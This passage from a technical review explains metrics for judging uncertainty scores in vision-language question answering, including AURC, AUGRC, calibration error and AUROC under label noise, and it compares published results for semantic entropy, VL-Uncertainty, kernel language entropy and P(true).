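For an accuracy of 0.6 and a limit of 20%, the ceiling is 0.75. The five answers only reach 0.6 because reaching the ceiling would mean adding three quarters of a wrong answer. Seifi and colleagues use this formula to separate the quality of the score from the accuracy of the model. A coverage of 0.5 is two thirds of the ceiling for a model that is right 60% of the time, but only half the ceiling for one that is right 80% of the time, which could have answered everything within the limit.

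*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a measured curve of error rate against coverage for 300 questions about videos. With no threshold, the system gave 296 answers, of which 23.6% were wrong. A stricter setting left 191 answers (63.7% coverage), of which 9.4% were wrong. If the score had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the system could have answered about 84% of the questions with an error rate of at most 10%.

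Low limits are much harder to meet. Whitehead and colleagues tested models with an accuracy above 70%. With its highest answer probability as the confidence score, one of these models could answer only 6.8% of the questions at a limit of 1%. A separate network, trained to predict whether the answer was right, raised this to 15.6%. At the same limit, a model with 70% accuracy could answer at most about 71% of the questions, but this is only a rough guide because their benchmark gives partial credit.

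These figures use the best threshold in hindsight. A working system has to choose its threshold beforehand, using other questions, so its actual risk may exceed the limit.

Sometimes it is easier to choose a penalty for a wrong answer than to set a limit. For this case, Whitehead and colleagues propose effective reliability, the average score over all questions when a right answer gets 1 point, no answer gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −c. With c = 1, giving two of the five answers and giving four of them both score 0.4. With c = 10, giving two still scores 0.4, but giving four scores −1.4.

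### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. For the five answers, it is (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.20.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. A wrong answer ranked kth by confidence adds 1/k to the risk when the system gives only its k most confident answers, 1/(k + 1) when it gives one more, and so on. Among 1,000 answers, a mistake ranked first therefore adds about eleven times as much to the average as a mistake in the middle.

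AURC can even be better for the worse system. Suppose one model answers 8 of 10 questions correctly, and its two mistakes are its most and least confident answers. Another model answers 7 correctly, and its mistakes rank fourth, fifth and sixth in confidence. The second model has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC (0.43 against 0.50), but a better AURC (0.26 against 0.30).

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in a real test of image classifiers. The method with higher accuracy and a better ordering of answers lost because a handful of its 446 mistakes were among its most confident answers. The images behind such mistakes were often ambiguous or wrongly labeled. This is a particular concern for benchmarks like POPE, where wrong labels account for many of a good model's recorded mistakes and the model is likely to be confident in many of those answers.

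Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the wrong answers given by all questions instead of by the answers given, as in the last column of the table. The area under this curve depends only on accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The five answers have an AUGRC of 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, compared with 0.08 for a perfect order and 0.20 for a random one. In the two-model comparison, the better model has an AUGRC of 0.10 and the other 0.17. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

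AUGRC still combines the model's accuracy, a, with how well the uncertainty score separates correct from incorrect answers, and a test of uncertainty scores should keep these apart. Of two models with the same AUROC, the more accurate one gets a better AUGRC. This does no harm when several scores are compared on the same answers, because a is then the same for all of them and AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does.

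### Flags and probabilities

A user may simply want a warning next to doubtful answers. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, measure how often such warnings are correct:

detection accuracy = (wrong answers with a flag + right answers without one) / all answers

With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags the answers at 0.6 and 0.8. It misses the wrong answer at 0.4 and flags the right one at 0.6, so its detection accuracy is 3/5. A program that never flagged anything would also get 3/5, because three of the five answers are right. With a threshold of 0.35 or 0.7, the accuracy is 4/5.

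Any detection accuracy therefore needs to be compared with the model's accuracy, which is what a program that flags nothing would score. In the experiments by Seifi and colleagues, the models' average accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school questions, was 84.9%, and the best detection accuracy was 85.7%. For each model and method, they fitted one threshold on up to 60 questions from each benchmark and applied it to all the benchmarks, so their detection accuracy also tests whether a threshold carries over from one kind of question to another.

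Calibration is a stricter requirement. If a score of 0.3 is meant as a 30% chance of error, then about 30% of the answers with that score should be wrong. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the N answers into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of wrong answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share wrong in bin b|, summed over the bins b

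With two bins, split at 0.5, the lower bin has an average score of 0.27 and a third of its answers are wrong. The upper bin has an average of 0.70 and half of its answers are wrong. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.12. It would be 0.04 with a single bin and 0.36 with ten bins, which put every answer in its own bin. ECE values from papers that use different bins are therefore hard to compare, especially on small benchmarks.

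A low ECE can also be worthless. A program that gives every answer a score of 0.4 has an ECE of zero on these five answers, because 40% of them are wrong, but nobody could use it to decide which answers to check. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared distance between the score and the truth, where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (score − y)²

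The five scores have a Brier score of 0.17, and the constant score of 0.4 has a Brier score of 0.24. Lower is better, so the Brier score reflects the information in the five scores. Seifi and colleagues found the same difference between ECE and the Brier score on real data. Every method had about the same ECE as a constant prediction, while the Brier score ranked the methods much as AUROC did.

Many uncertainty scores are not probabilities. The fridge answer had a semantic entropy of 1.79, which cannot be a chance of error because it is above 1. Seifi and colleagues used labelled answers to convert each score into an error rate before computing the ECE or the Brier score. They therefore measured the calibration of the score and the conversion together.

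### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within each pair. The table shows what happens to the other statistics when that order stays the same but the score values or the proportion of right answers changes. In the middle column, the right answers score 0.91, 0.93 and 0.96 and the wrong ones 0.94 and 0.98. The last column uses the original scores but has ten copies of each right answer, so 30 answers are right and two are wrong.

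| Statistic | Original scores | Scores squeezed above 0.9 | Ten times as many right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUPRC, wrong answers positive | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Coverage at 20% risk | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Detection accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| ECE, two bins | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Squeezing the scores ruins their calibration and makes the old threshold useless, because it now flags every answer. Adding right answers lowers the error rate to 6%, so the system can answer every question and stay within the 20% limit without using the score. But a reviewer who wants to catch both mistakes has to check twelve answers, ten of which are right.

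A score with an AUROC of 0.83 could therefore be ready to use, or it could first need a new threshold and a conversion to probabilities. The conversion is often easy with labelled answers. Poor ranking is a more serious problem because no order-preserving rescaling can fix it, which is a good reason to report AUROC first.

### Pooling easy and hard questions

Pooling benchmarks can make a useless uncertainty score look good, as can pooling claims from different reports. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on benchmark A and 50 of 100 on benchmark B, and the score is 0.2 for every answer on A and 0.7 for every answer on B. Within each benchmark, every wrong answer has the same score as every right one, so the AUROC is 0.5. When the two benchmarks are pooled, the AUROC rises to about 0.74 because most of the wrong answers come from B, where the score is higher.

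The pooled set has 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which form 8,400 right-wrong pairs. In 50 × 90 = 4,500 of them, the wrong answer comes from B and the right one from A, so the wrong answer has the higher score. In 10 × 50 = 500 pairs, the right answer has the higher score. The remaining 3,400 are ties, which each count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.74, even though the score depends only on which benchmark the answer comes from.

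Pooling can also make a good score look poor. If the score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly within each benchmark, but every value on A is higher than every value on B, perhaps because A requires longer answers, the pooled AUROC is only 0.46.

The 0.74 does carry some information. A company whose users ask both kinds of question might find it useful to know that the answers to one kind need more checking, but it could learn that without an uncertainty score. The remedy is again to compute the AUROC within each group and average the results, though a single benchmark can also contain easy and hard question types, such as POPE's random and adversarial questions.

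AUPRC has another weakness with mixed questions. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% positive cases, and repeatedly made whichever small correction raised the overall AUPRC most. The corrections mainly benefited the group with more positives, and in a more realistic version of the simulation the order within the other group got worse. With AUROC, both groups improved together. The effect was less consistent in real datasets where the groups had similar rates of positives. This suggests that choosing an uncertainty score by pooled AUPRC would favour scores that work on the kinds of questions with the highest rate of wrong answers.

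### How much of a lead is chance

A benchmark contains a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another sample would give a different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil's formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC A from the number of wrong answers n_w and right answers n_r:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_w × n_r)

with Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The table gives the intervals for an AUROC of 0.75 when 40% of the answers are wrong. The last column is for the difference between two scores on the same answers.

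| Questions | 95% interval for one score | Margin for a difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.62 to 0.88 | ± 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.67 to 0.83 | ± 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.73 to 0.77 | ± 0.01 |

The margin for a difference is smaller because a question that is difficult for one score tends to be difficult for the other. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) takes this correlation into account, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for the same reason. If ρ is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is

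SE_diff = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

The table assumes ρ = 0.8. With ρ = 0.5, the margin for 60 questions would be ± 0.13.

The rarer label limits the precision, so the total number of questions can be misleading. If only 40 of 2,000 answers are wrong, the interval is 0.66 to 0.84, about as wide as for 150 questions with 60 wrong answers. Risk estimates have the same problem. At the strictest setting in the video study, the system gave 52 answers and one was wrong, a risk of 1.9%. The true risk could be from almost zero to about 10%.

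Questions about the same image are not independent, and neither are claims from the same report. Miller shows how to correct the standard error for such groups. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. POPE has six questions per photograph in each version, so it would need the same kind of correction.

Repeating the experiment does not solve this problem. Seifi and colleagues ran everything with three random seeds, and the standard deviation of their averaged AUROCs was at most 0.01, but this measures only the variation from randomness in the models' answers. The 60 questions in LLaVA-Bench, the benchmark with the fridge question, were the same in every run and for all twelve models, so the extra runs and models don't show how the results would change with 60 different questions.

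If the judge model could have labelled an answer differently, its labels add another source of variation. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) estimated this variation for questions without images. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured performance reached 0.04, and averaging the results from four judges roughly halved it.

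*Mutual Colormap Dependence* (Vohra, Jiang and Xu, 2026) compares two uncertainty scores on biomedical images. One measures how much a model's answers vary when the image is recoloured, and the other how much they vary when the model gets the same grey image repeatedly. Across four models and three datasets, with 50, 64 and 200 questions, only one of the twelve AURC comparisons showed a reliable difference. In that comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 50-question set, recolouring did better, with an AURC lower by 0.069 and an interval from 0.017 to 0.120. For Qwen3-VL on the same questions, recolouring was worse by 0.071, but the interval reached zero. Without the intervals, a reader might have concluded that the best score depends on the model.

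When many scores are compared, one is more likely to lead by chance. Suppose ten scores are equally good, each with a true AUROC of 0.75, and the correlation between their estimates is 0.8. The top score will lead the average of the ten by about 0.05 on 60 questions, but by less than 0.01 on 2,000.

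## What comparisons of uncertainty scores have found

In November 2024, Zhang and colleagues presented VL-Uncertainty, a version of semantic entropy for questions about images. They reasoned that a model that can answer a question reliably should give the same answer when the image is slightly blurred and the question is reworded.

1. The model answers the original question at temperature 0.1. Comparing this answer with the benchmark's reference answer gives the label.
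2. A program makes five increasingly blurred copies of the image, and a small language model rewords the question five times, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5.
3. The program pairs the least blurred copy with the lowest-temperature rewording, and so on up to the most blurred. The model answers each pair at a higher temperature.
4. The score is the semantic entropy of the five answers, based on the share in each group.
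5. If the entropy is above 1, the program flags the original answer as a hallucination.

With only five answers, the program flags an answer unless at least three of the five share a meaning. A split of three, one and one has an entropy of 0.95, which is below the threshold, while a split of two, two and one has 1.05, which is above it. Two groups can't have an entropy above 0.69, so on a question with two options the program flags nothing unless the model replies with something other than the options.

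The comparison of VL-Uncertainty with semantic entropy covered ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and four benchmarks: LLaVA-Bench, ScienceQA, MM-Vet (218 open questions that combine several skills) and MMMU (college-level multiple-choice questions). VL-Uncertainty had higher detection accuracy in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Its average lead was 9.7 points on LLaVA-Bench, 6.5 on MM-Vet, 3.5 on MMMU and 2.6 on ScienceQA. The MMMU figure is doubtful because the semantic entropy results for the first five models are identical to those for the other five.

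Zhang and colleagues compared settings on MM-Vet, which is also one of the four test sets, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. Detection accuracy was 82.1% with the settings they adopted and 72.5% with no blurring or rewording. Other blur strengths gave 74% to 76%, and a larger rewording model gave 73%, so small changes removed most of the gain. The fixed threshold might explain the lead on LLaVA-Bench, which tuning on MM-Vet doesn't explain. Blurring and rewording make the answers vary more, which raises more of their uncertainty scores above the threshold of 1. If most of a model's answers are wrong, flagging more of them raises detection accuracy even when the ranking is no better. AUROC would have measured the ranking separately, but the paper reports only detection accuracy.

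### Three families of score on twelve models

Seifi and colleagues published a much broader comparison in September 2026. They used twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with two generations of each series and three sizes per generation, from 2 to 72 billion parameters. The scores fell into three families, based on asking the model about its own answer, measuring token probabilities, or comparing the meanings of repeated answers.

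They grouped the benchmarks by answer length. ScienceQA, MMMU and MM-Vet have short answers. FSVQA, from which they took 200 questions, requires full-sentence answers. LLaVA-Bench has long answers, as does a second version of MM-Vet with an added instruction to be detailed and thorough. The table gives the average AUROC over the twelve models. Its second column shows how many times the vision-language model runs per question, including the run that produces the answer.

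| Score | Runs | Short | Sentence | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying "unknown" | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
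| VL-Uncertainty, ten samples | 11 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Kernel language entropy performs best on short and long answers, and P(true) performs best on sentences. On short answers, token entropy at temperature 1 is almost as good as kernel language entropy and needs two runs instead of eleven. Stated confidence does badly because 81% of the replies with a readable number give the highest possible confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Of all replies, 10% contain no readable number.

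Kernel language entropy's lead on short answers comes from MM-Vet, where it scored 0.81 and token entropy scored 0.74. Token entropy scored slightly higher on ScienceQA (0.79 against 0.78) and clearly higher on MMMU (0.72 against 0.68). On multiple-choice questions, the ten sampled answers usually agree, which leaves little variation for methods that measure disagreement. The answers fell into 1.4 groups on average for ScienceQA and 2.3 for MMMU, compared with more than five for the open questions.

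On MM-Vet, kernel language entropy also beat semantic entropy by 0.10, although both used the same ten answers and the same entailment judgments. Seifi and colleagues attribute this to its graded similarities, which still distinguish questions when the answers are spread over many groups. Two of their printed examples suggest another cause. In both, semantic entropy is 2.30, its maximum for ten answers, while kernel language entropy is 0.15, its minimum. The token entropy at temperature 1 is zero at every position, so the model must have produced the same text each time. Semantic entropy appears to have counted identical answers as different ones. If this happened often, the table understates how well semantic entropy performs on MM-Vet, and probably how well VL-Uncertainty does too, since it groups answers in the same way.

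The result for sentences depends on 200 questions and, surprisingly heavily, on one generation of models. P(true) had an AUROC of roughly 0.83 for the three Qwen2-VL models but about 0.68 for the other nine, which is no better than kernel language entropy's average over all twelve. Some of the questions are also matters of opinion, such as whether a cat is mad (the reference answer is yes). On such questions, a model that would reply "unknown" if allowed has a good chance of disagreeing with the reference when it has to give an answer. This may partly explain why replying "unknown" works better here than on other benchmarks.

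The two versions of MM-Vet give cleaner evidence about the effect of answer length, because only the instruction differs. Accuracy was almost the same, at 55.4% for short answers and 54.6% for long ones. But with long answers, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57 and that of kernel language entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.75. The AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and that of semantic entropy hardly changed. The models also answered "unknown" less often when asked for long answers, for 3.3% of the questions compared with 16.8% when asked for short ones.

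Question format had less effect on how the uncertainty scores ranked. When Seifi and colleagues removed the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but token entropy, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy remained the top three scores, within 0.03 of one another in both formats. Without the options, the two semantic scores moved from just behind token entropy to just ahead of it.

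### Why temperature matters so much

Measuring token entropy at temperature 1 instead of 0.1 raised its AUROC on short answers from 0.62 to 0.75. The low temperature pushed the entropy towards zero, and so did a filter that kept only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% at each position before the program computed the entropy. For example, temperature 0.1 turns a split of 0.6 to 0.4 into 0.98 to 0.02, so the filter keeps a single token and the entropy is exactly zero. The same happens to any two-way split at least as uneven as 0.56 to 0.44.

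A large share of the answers must therefore have tied at zero. This would also explain why the low-temperature token scores had a coverage of zero on MMMU, because no threshold can separate tied answers and more than 20% of them were wrong. The poor result is for entropy computed after this cut. Entropy computed from the full distribution might do better.

Seifi and colleagues generate a second answer at temperature 1 because a different token early in an answer changes all the later probabilities. The second run isn't necessary when the answer is a single token, such as an option number. The first token's probabilities depend only on the image and the question, so a program could recompute them at temperature 1 from the first run.

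### Larger models judge their own answers better

Of the three leading scores, only P(true) improved clearly with model size. Its average AUROC was 0.66 for 2B models, 0.71 for 7B and 8B models, and 0.75 for models from 26B to 72B. Kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75, and token entropy between 0.67 and 0.68. On long answers, P(true) overtook the sampling methods in the largest group, with 0.76 compared with 0.73 for VL-Uncertainty and 0.72 for kernel language entropy.

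Asking a large model about its own answer may therefore work better than sampling ten more answers, and it takes much less compute. However, each size group has only four models, and the improvement with size was uneven. In the InternVL3.5 series, P(true) scored 0.71 at both 2B and 8B, and 0.74 at 38B.

AUROC differed less between models (0.67 to 0.75) than between scores (0.59 to 0.74). But coverage at 20% risk differed more between models (0.20 to 0.61) than between scores (0.17 to 0.46), mainly because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to exclude. Someone who wants a system to answer more questions would often gain more from a better model than from a better score.

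### Coverage compared with its ceiling

The best coverage at 20% risk was 0.51 on short answers, 0.65 on sentences and 0.36 on long answers. Seifi and colleagues calculate from the models' average accuracy that a perfect ranking would reach 0.78, 0.86 and 0.70, so the best scores reached about half to three quarters of the possible coverage. They conclude that none of the methods is ready for uses where safety matters.

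The ceiling for short answers is slightly too high because it is based on the average accuracy across three very different benchmarks. On ScienceQA, the average accuracy is above 80%, so the ceiling is capped at 1. Calculating a ceiling for each benchmark and then averaging them gives at most about 0.76.

The overall coverage of 0.51 also hides large differences between benchmarks. Kernel language entropy let the models answer about 95% of the questions on ScienceQA and 49% on MM-Vet, but only 8% on MMMU, where a perfect ranking would have allowed 57%. P(true) did best on MMMU, with 20%. On ScienceQA, nearly all the methods reached at least 90%, because the models were accurate enough without much help from a score.

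On long answers, P(true) had a coverage of 0.20 with the 2B models and 0.53 with the largest ones. Larger models are more accurate, which raises the highest coverage a score can reach, and P(true) also ranks their answers better.

### Choosing the score by answer length

Different scores perform best at different answer lengths, so Seifi and colleagues also tested a rule that picks a score after the model has answered. The rule uses maximum token entropy at temperature 1 for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. Because the two scores have different scales, a program first converts each to an estimated error rate, using answers with known labels.

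The rule's average AUROC was 0.74, the same as for kernel language entropy, but the rule uses two runs instead of eleven. Adding a third run, in which the prompt allows the model to say "unknown", raised the average AUROC to 0.79. If the model says "unknown" in that run, the original answer gets the highest possible uncertainty. The gain was largest on sentences (0.72 to 0.79) and smallest on long answers (0.73 to 0.74), where models rarely say "unknown". Coverage at 20% risk stayed at 0.48.

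Most of the lead over kernel language entropy therefore comes from the "unknown" reply, not from switching between scores. That reply could be used with any score, but Seifi and colleagues do not report a result for kernel language entropy combined with it across all answer lengths. When they used kernel language entropy for long answers only, the AUROC was 0.78.

The rule was also chosen after seeing which scores did well on these benchmarks, and some of the labelled answers used for the conversion were also in the test, including all 60 from LLaVA-Bench. This overlap could have helped the rule more than a single score, because the conversion determines how a short answer ranks against a long one. However, the choice between semantic entropy, kernel language entropy and P(true) for long answers changed the result by at most 0.01, so the rule's performance depended little on which of the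 three was used. A test on new benchmarks would show whether the rule keeps its advantage.

### A different way to compare answers

Semantic entropy, VL-Uncertainty and kernel language entropy all depend on a component that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Seifi and colleagues used the same language model as this component for all three scores, so its mistakes could affect all of them. Hoche and colleagues, also in September 2026, kept the formulas but replaced the component.

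Their replacement is an encoder, a network that turns a question and one answer into a vector. They trained it on text alone, in four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 3,160 factual questions ten times.
2. A judge model labelled each answer right or wrong against the reference.
3. For each of the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one, a program formed triplets: a right answer a, a second right answer a⁺ and a wrong answer a⁻.
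4. Training adjusted the encoder to reduce the following loss, where s is the similarity of two vectors:

   loss = max(0, s(a, a⁻) − s(a, a⁺) + 0.2)

The loss is zero when the similarity between the two right answers exceeds the similarity between the first right answer and the wrong one by at least 0.2. The wrong answer belongs to the same question and often has nearly the same wording, so the encoder has to distinguish the answers by the fact that differs. When Hoche and colleagues took the wrong answers from other questions instead, the AUROC of their best score fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

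The encoder was tested on three language models and three vision-language models (Idefics2-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B), with three datasets for each kind of model. Every model gave 20 sampled answers per question. Over the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the best existing score had a mean AUROC of 0.68 and the best new one 0.76. The new encoder improved the result in 120 of 126 comparisons. It also cut the time to compare the answers to one question from about 1.2 seconds to 0.04 seconds or less.

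The gain was much smaller for images than for text. The table gives averages over the three models and three datasets of each kind. The cosine score is an entropy computed from the similarities between answer vectors. Its original version uses a general-purpose sentence encoder. For token entropy, the new encoder only supplies weights that make words carrying the answer count more.

| Score | Images, original | Images, new encoder | Text, original | Text, new encoder |
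|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Kernel language entropy (best version) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Cosine score | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

For images, the best score improved from 0.70 to 0.73. The largest gains were on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. The version of kernel language entropy in the table rose from 0.70 to 0.76 on that dataset, but stayed between 0.68 and 0.69 on AdVQA, a set of adversarial questions. Of the six comparisons in which the new encoder did worse, three involve kernel language entropy on AdVQA. OK-VQA is probably closer to the factual questions the encoder was trained on. An encoder trained on answers about pictures might do better, but this experiment didn't include one.

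The encoder learned from labels of right and wrong, so it might have learned to recognise true answers instead of matching ones. It would then place wrong answers far apart even when they agree, which would raise the AUROC without measuring disagreement. In response, Hoche and colleagues report that the encoder gives a similarity of 0.98 to two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France, about the same as for two that name Paris. An encoder that measures agreement should do this, but these are only two pairs of answers to one very easy question. Measuring the similarity of many repeated wrong answers would be a better test.

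### Which answer receives the label

Semantic entropy is computed from a set of sampled answers, but each question needs one correctness label. In their main results, Hoche and colleagues label the greedy answer, which comes from always picking the most probable token. Zhang and colleagues and Seifi and colleagues label answers generated at temperature 0.1, which are close to greedy. The alternative is to label every sampled answer and give the question the majority label.

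The two methods can label the same question differently. Suppose 8 of 20 sampled answers are right and the other 12 are wrong in 12 different ways. The greedy answer is likely to be right, because the right answer is the most common one, but the majority label is "wrong" because fewer than half of the samples are right. The entropy is high, so this question counts against semantic entropy under the first method and in its favour under the second.

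Every score had a higher AUROC with majority labels. The best new score rose from 0.76 to 0.80 and the original semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.63, while mean token entropy, which is computed from the greedy answer alone, rose by only 0.005. The new encoder still improved every method, by slightly more than before. Hoche and colleagues report that the order is the same under both kinds of label. This is true when each method is compared with its own improved version, but among the original methods, two pairs with nearly equal AUROCs swapped places. One pair was the cosine score and a version of kernel language entropy, which had differed by 0.002.

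The increase does not mean that majority labels are more accurate, because they define a right answer partly by agreement among the samples. A question gets the majority label "right" only if more than half of its sampled answers are right. Because right answers mean the same thing, at least 11 of the 20 answers then belong in one group, which limits the semantic entropy to 1.68 if the answers are grouped correctly (the maximum for 20 different answers is 3.00). Labelling the greedy answer avoids this, and is also the better choice when users will see that answer.

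### Conflicting results for VL-Uncertainty

VL-Uncertainty outperformed semantic entropy in almost every comparison in its original test and tied with it in the study by Seifi and colleagues. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested both as baselines for its own score, which measures how much a model relies on the image. Across four models and four datasets, VL-Uncertainty beat semantic entropy in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

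All three studies included MM-Vet, so their results for the same 218 questions can be put side by side.

| Study | Models | Labels | Statistic | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | match with reference | detection accuracy, threshold of 1 | 65.3% | 71.8% |
| Seifi and colleagues | 12 | GPT-4o | detection accuracy, fitted threshold | 68.7% | 68.8% |
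| Seifi and colleagues | 12 | GPT-4o | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Park and colleagues | 4 | GPT-5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The first two rows show the same kind of statistic, but the thresholds were set differently. VL-Uncertainty's lead disappeared when each score had its own fitted threshold. This fits the suspicion that a threshold of 1 suited the more varied answers that blurring and rewording produce. The number of samples also differed, with five in the original test and ten in the later one. On a subset of the data, Seifi and colleagues also added blurring and rewording to semantic entropy, separately and together, and the AUROC was 0.66 or 0.67 every time.

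VL-Uncertainty's lead in the last row comes mostly from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With that model, it had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all four of Park and colleagues' datasets, by an average of 11 points. With the other three models, each score was higher in six of the twelve comparisons, and semantic entropy was ahead by an average of one point. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy was close to chance on three of the datasets, and so was EigenScore, another method that compares sampled answers. Perhaps the model gave nearly the same answer every time it was sampled, and its answers varied more when VL-Uncertainty blurred the image and reworded the question. But in Hoche and colleagues' tests of the same model, which used 20 samples and other datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.62, so the near-chance results may depend on the sampling settings or the questions.

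*VLM-UQBench* is harder to compare with these results because it also tests whether a score responds to uncertainty introduced through the image or the question. A method that blurs images could do well on that test and still be no better than semantic entropy at finding wrong answers.

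## What wrong labels do to the result

The comparisons so far assume that every correctness label is right. But the corrections to POPE imply that about 5.5% of its labels are wrong, not counting the ambiguous ones, and judge models make mistakes too. The effect of these errors on AUROC depends on how many labels are wrong, how accurate the model is, and whether the mislabelled answers have unusual uncertainty scores.

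### Errors that fall at random

Let A be the true AUROC of an uncertainty score. Let α be the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and β the share of answers marked right that are really wrong. Assume labelling errors are unrelated to the score, so that a mislabelled right answer is as likely to have a high score as any other right answer.

To compute the AUROC, a program compares answers marked wrong with answers marked right. Each pair is one of four kinds:

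| Marked wrong, really | Marked right, really | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer marked wrong has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| right | right | α(1 − β) | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − α)β | 0.5 |
| right | wrong | αβ | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β)A + (α + β)/2 = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

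Random errors therefore pull the AUROC towards 0.5, and a score no better than chance stays at 0.5. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this relation for classifiers in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, and Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) derived it differently in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula. If every label has the same chance p of being flipped, then

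measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

Their derivation assumes balanced classes. If half of the answers are actually wrong, flipping labels at rate p mislabels equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so α = β = p and the general formula reduces to theirs. In that case, flipping 5% of the labels lowers a true AUROC of 0.90 to a measured 0.86.

### Five per cent of labels, half of the recorded mistakes

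Good models are not wrong half the time. If π is the share of answers that are really wrong, the flip rate p gives

α = (1 − π)p / [π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p]

β = πp / [πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)]

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. On average, 2.5 of the wrong answers are labeled right, and the other 47.5 are still labeled wrong. But 5% of the 950 right answers, also 47.5, are labeled wrong too. Half of the 95 answers labeled wrong are therefore right, so α is 0.5, while the share of answers labeled right that are wrong, β, is only 0.003. A true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.5 + 0.497 × 0.40, or about 0.70.

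The table shows how the same 5% of flipped labels affects models of different accuracy.

| Answers really wrong | Answers marked wrong that are right (α) | Measured, if the true AUROC is 0.90 | Measured, if the true AUROC is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 72% | 0.61 | 0.58 |

AUROC is independent of the proportion of wrong answers only when the labels are perfect. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows the same for recall and other measures that people choose because they are supposed to be independent of class proportions.

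The example's accuracies of 90.5% on the original labels and 95% on the corrected ones are close to a real case. Neuhaus and Hein report 90.3% and 94.8% for Ovis2-4B. On a yes/no question, a wrong reference answer flips the correctness label whichever answer the model gives, so the correctness labels have the same error rate as POPE's reference answers. Neuhaus and Hein compared models and did not test uncertainty scores, so they did not measure the fall from 0.90 to 0.70, which is a calculation.

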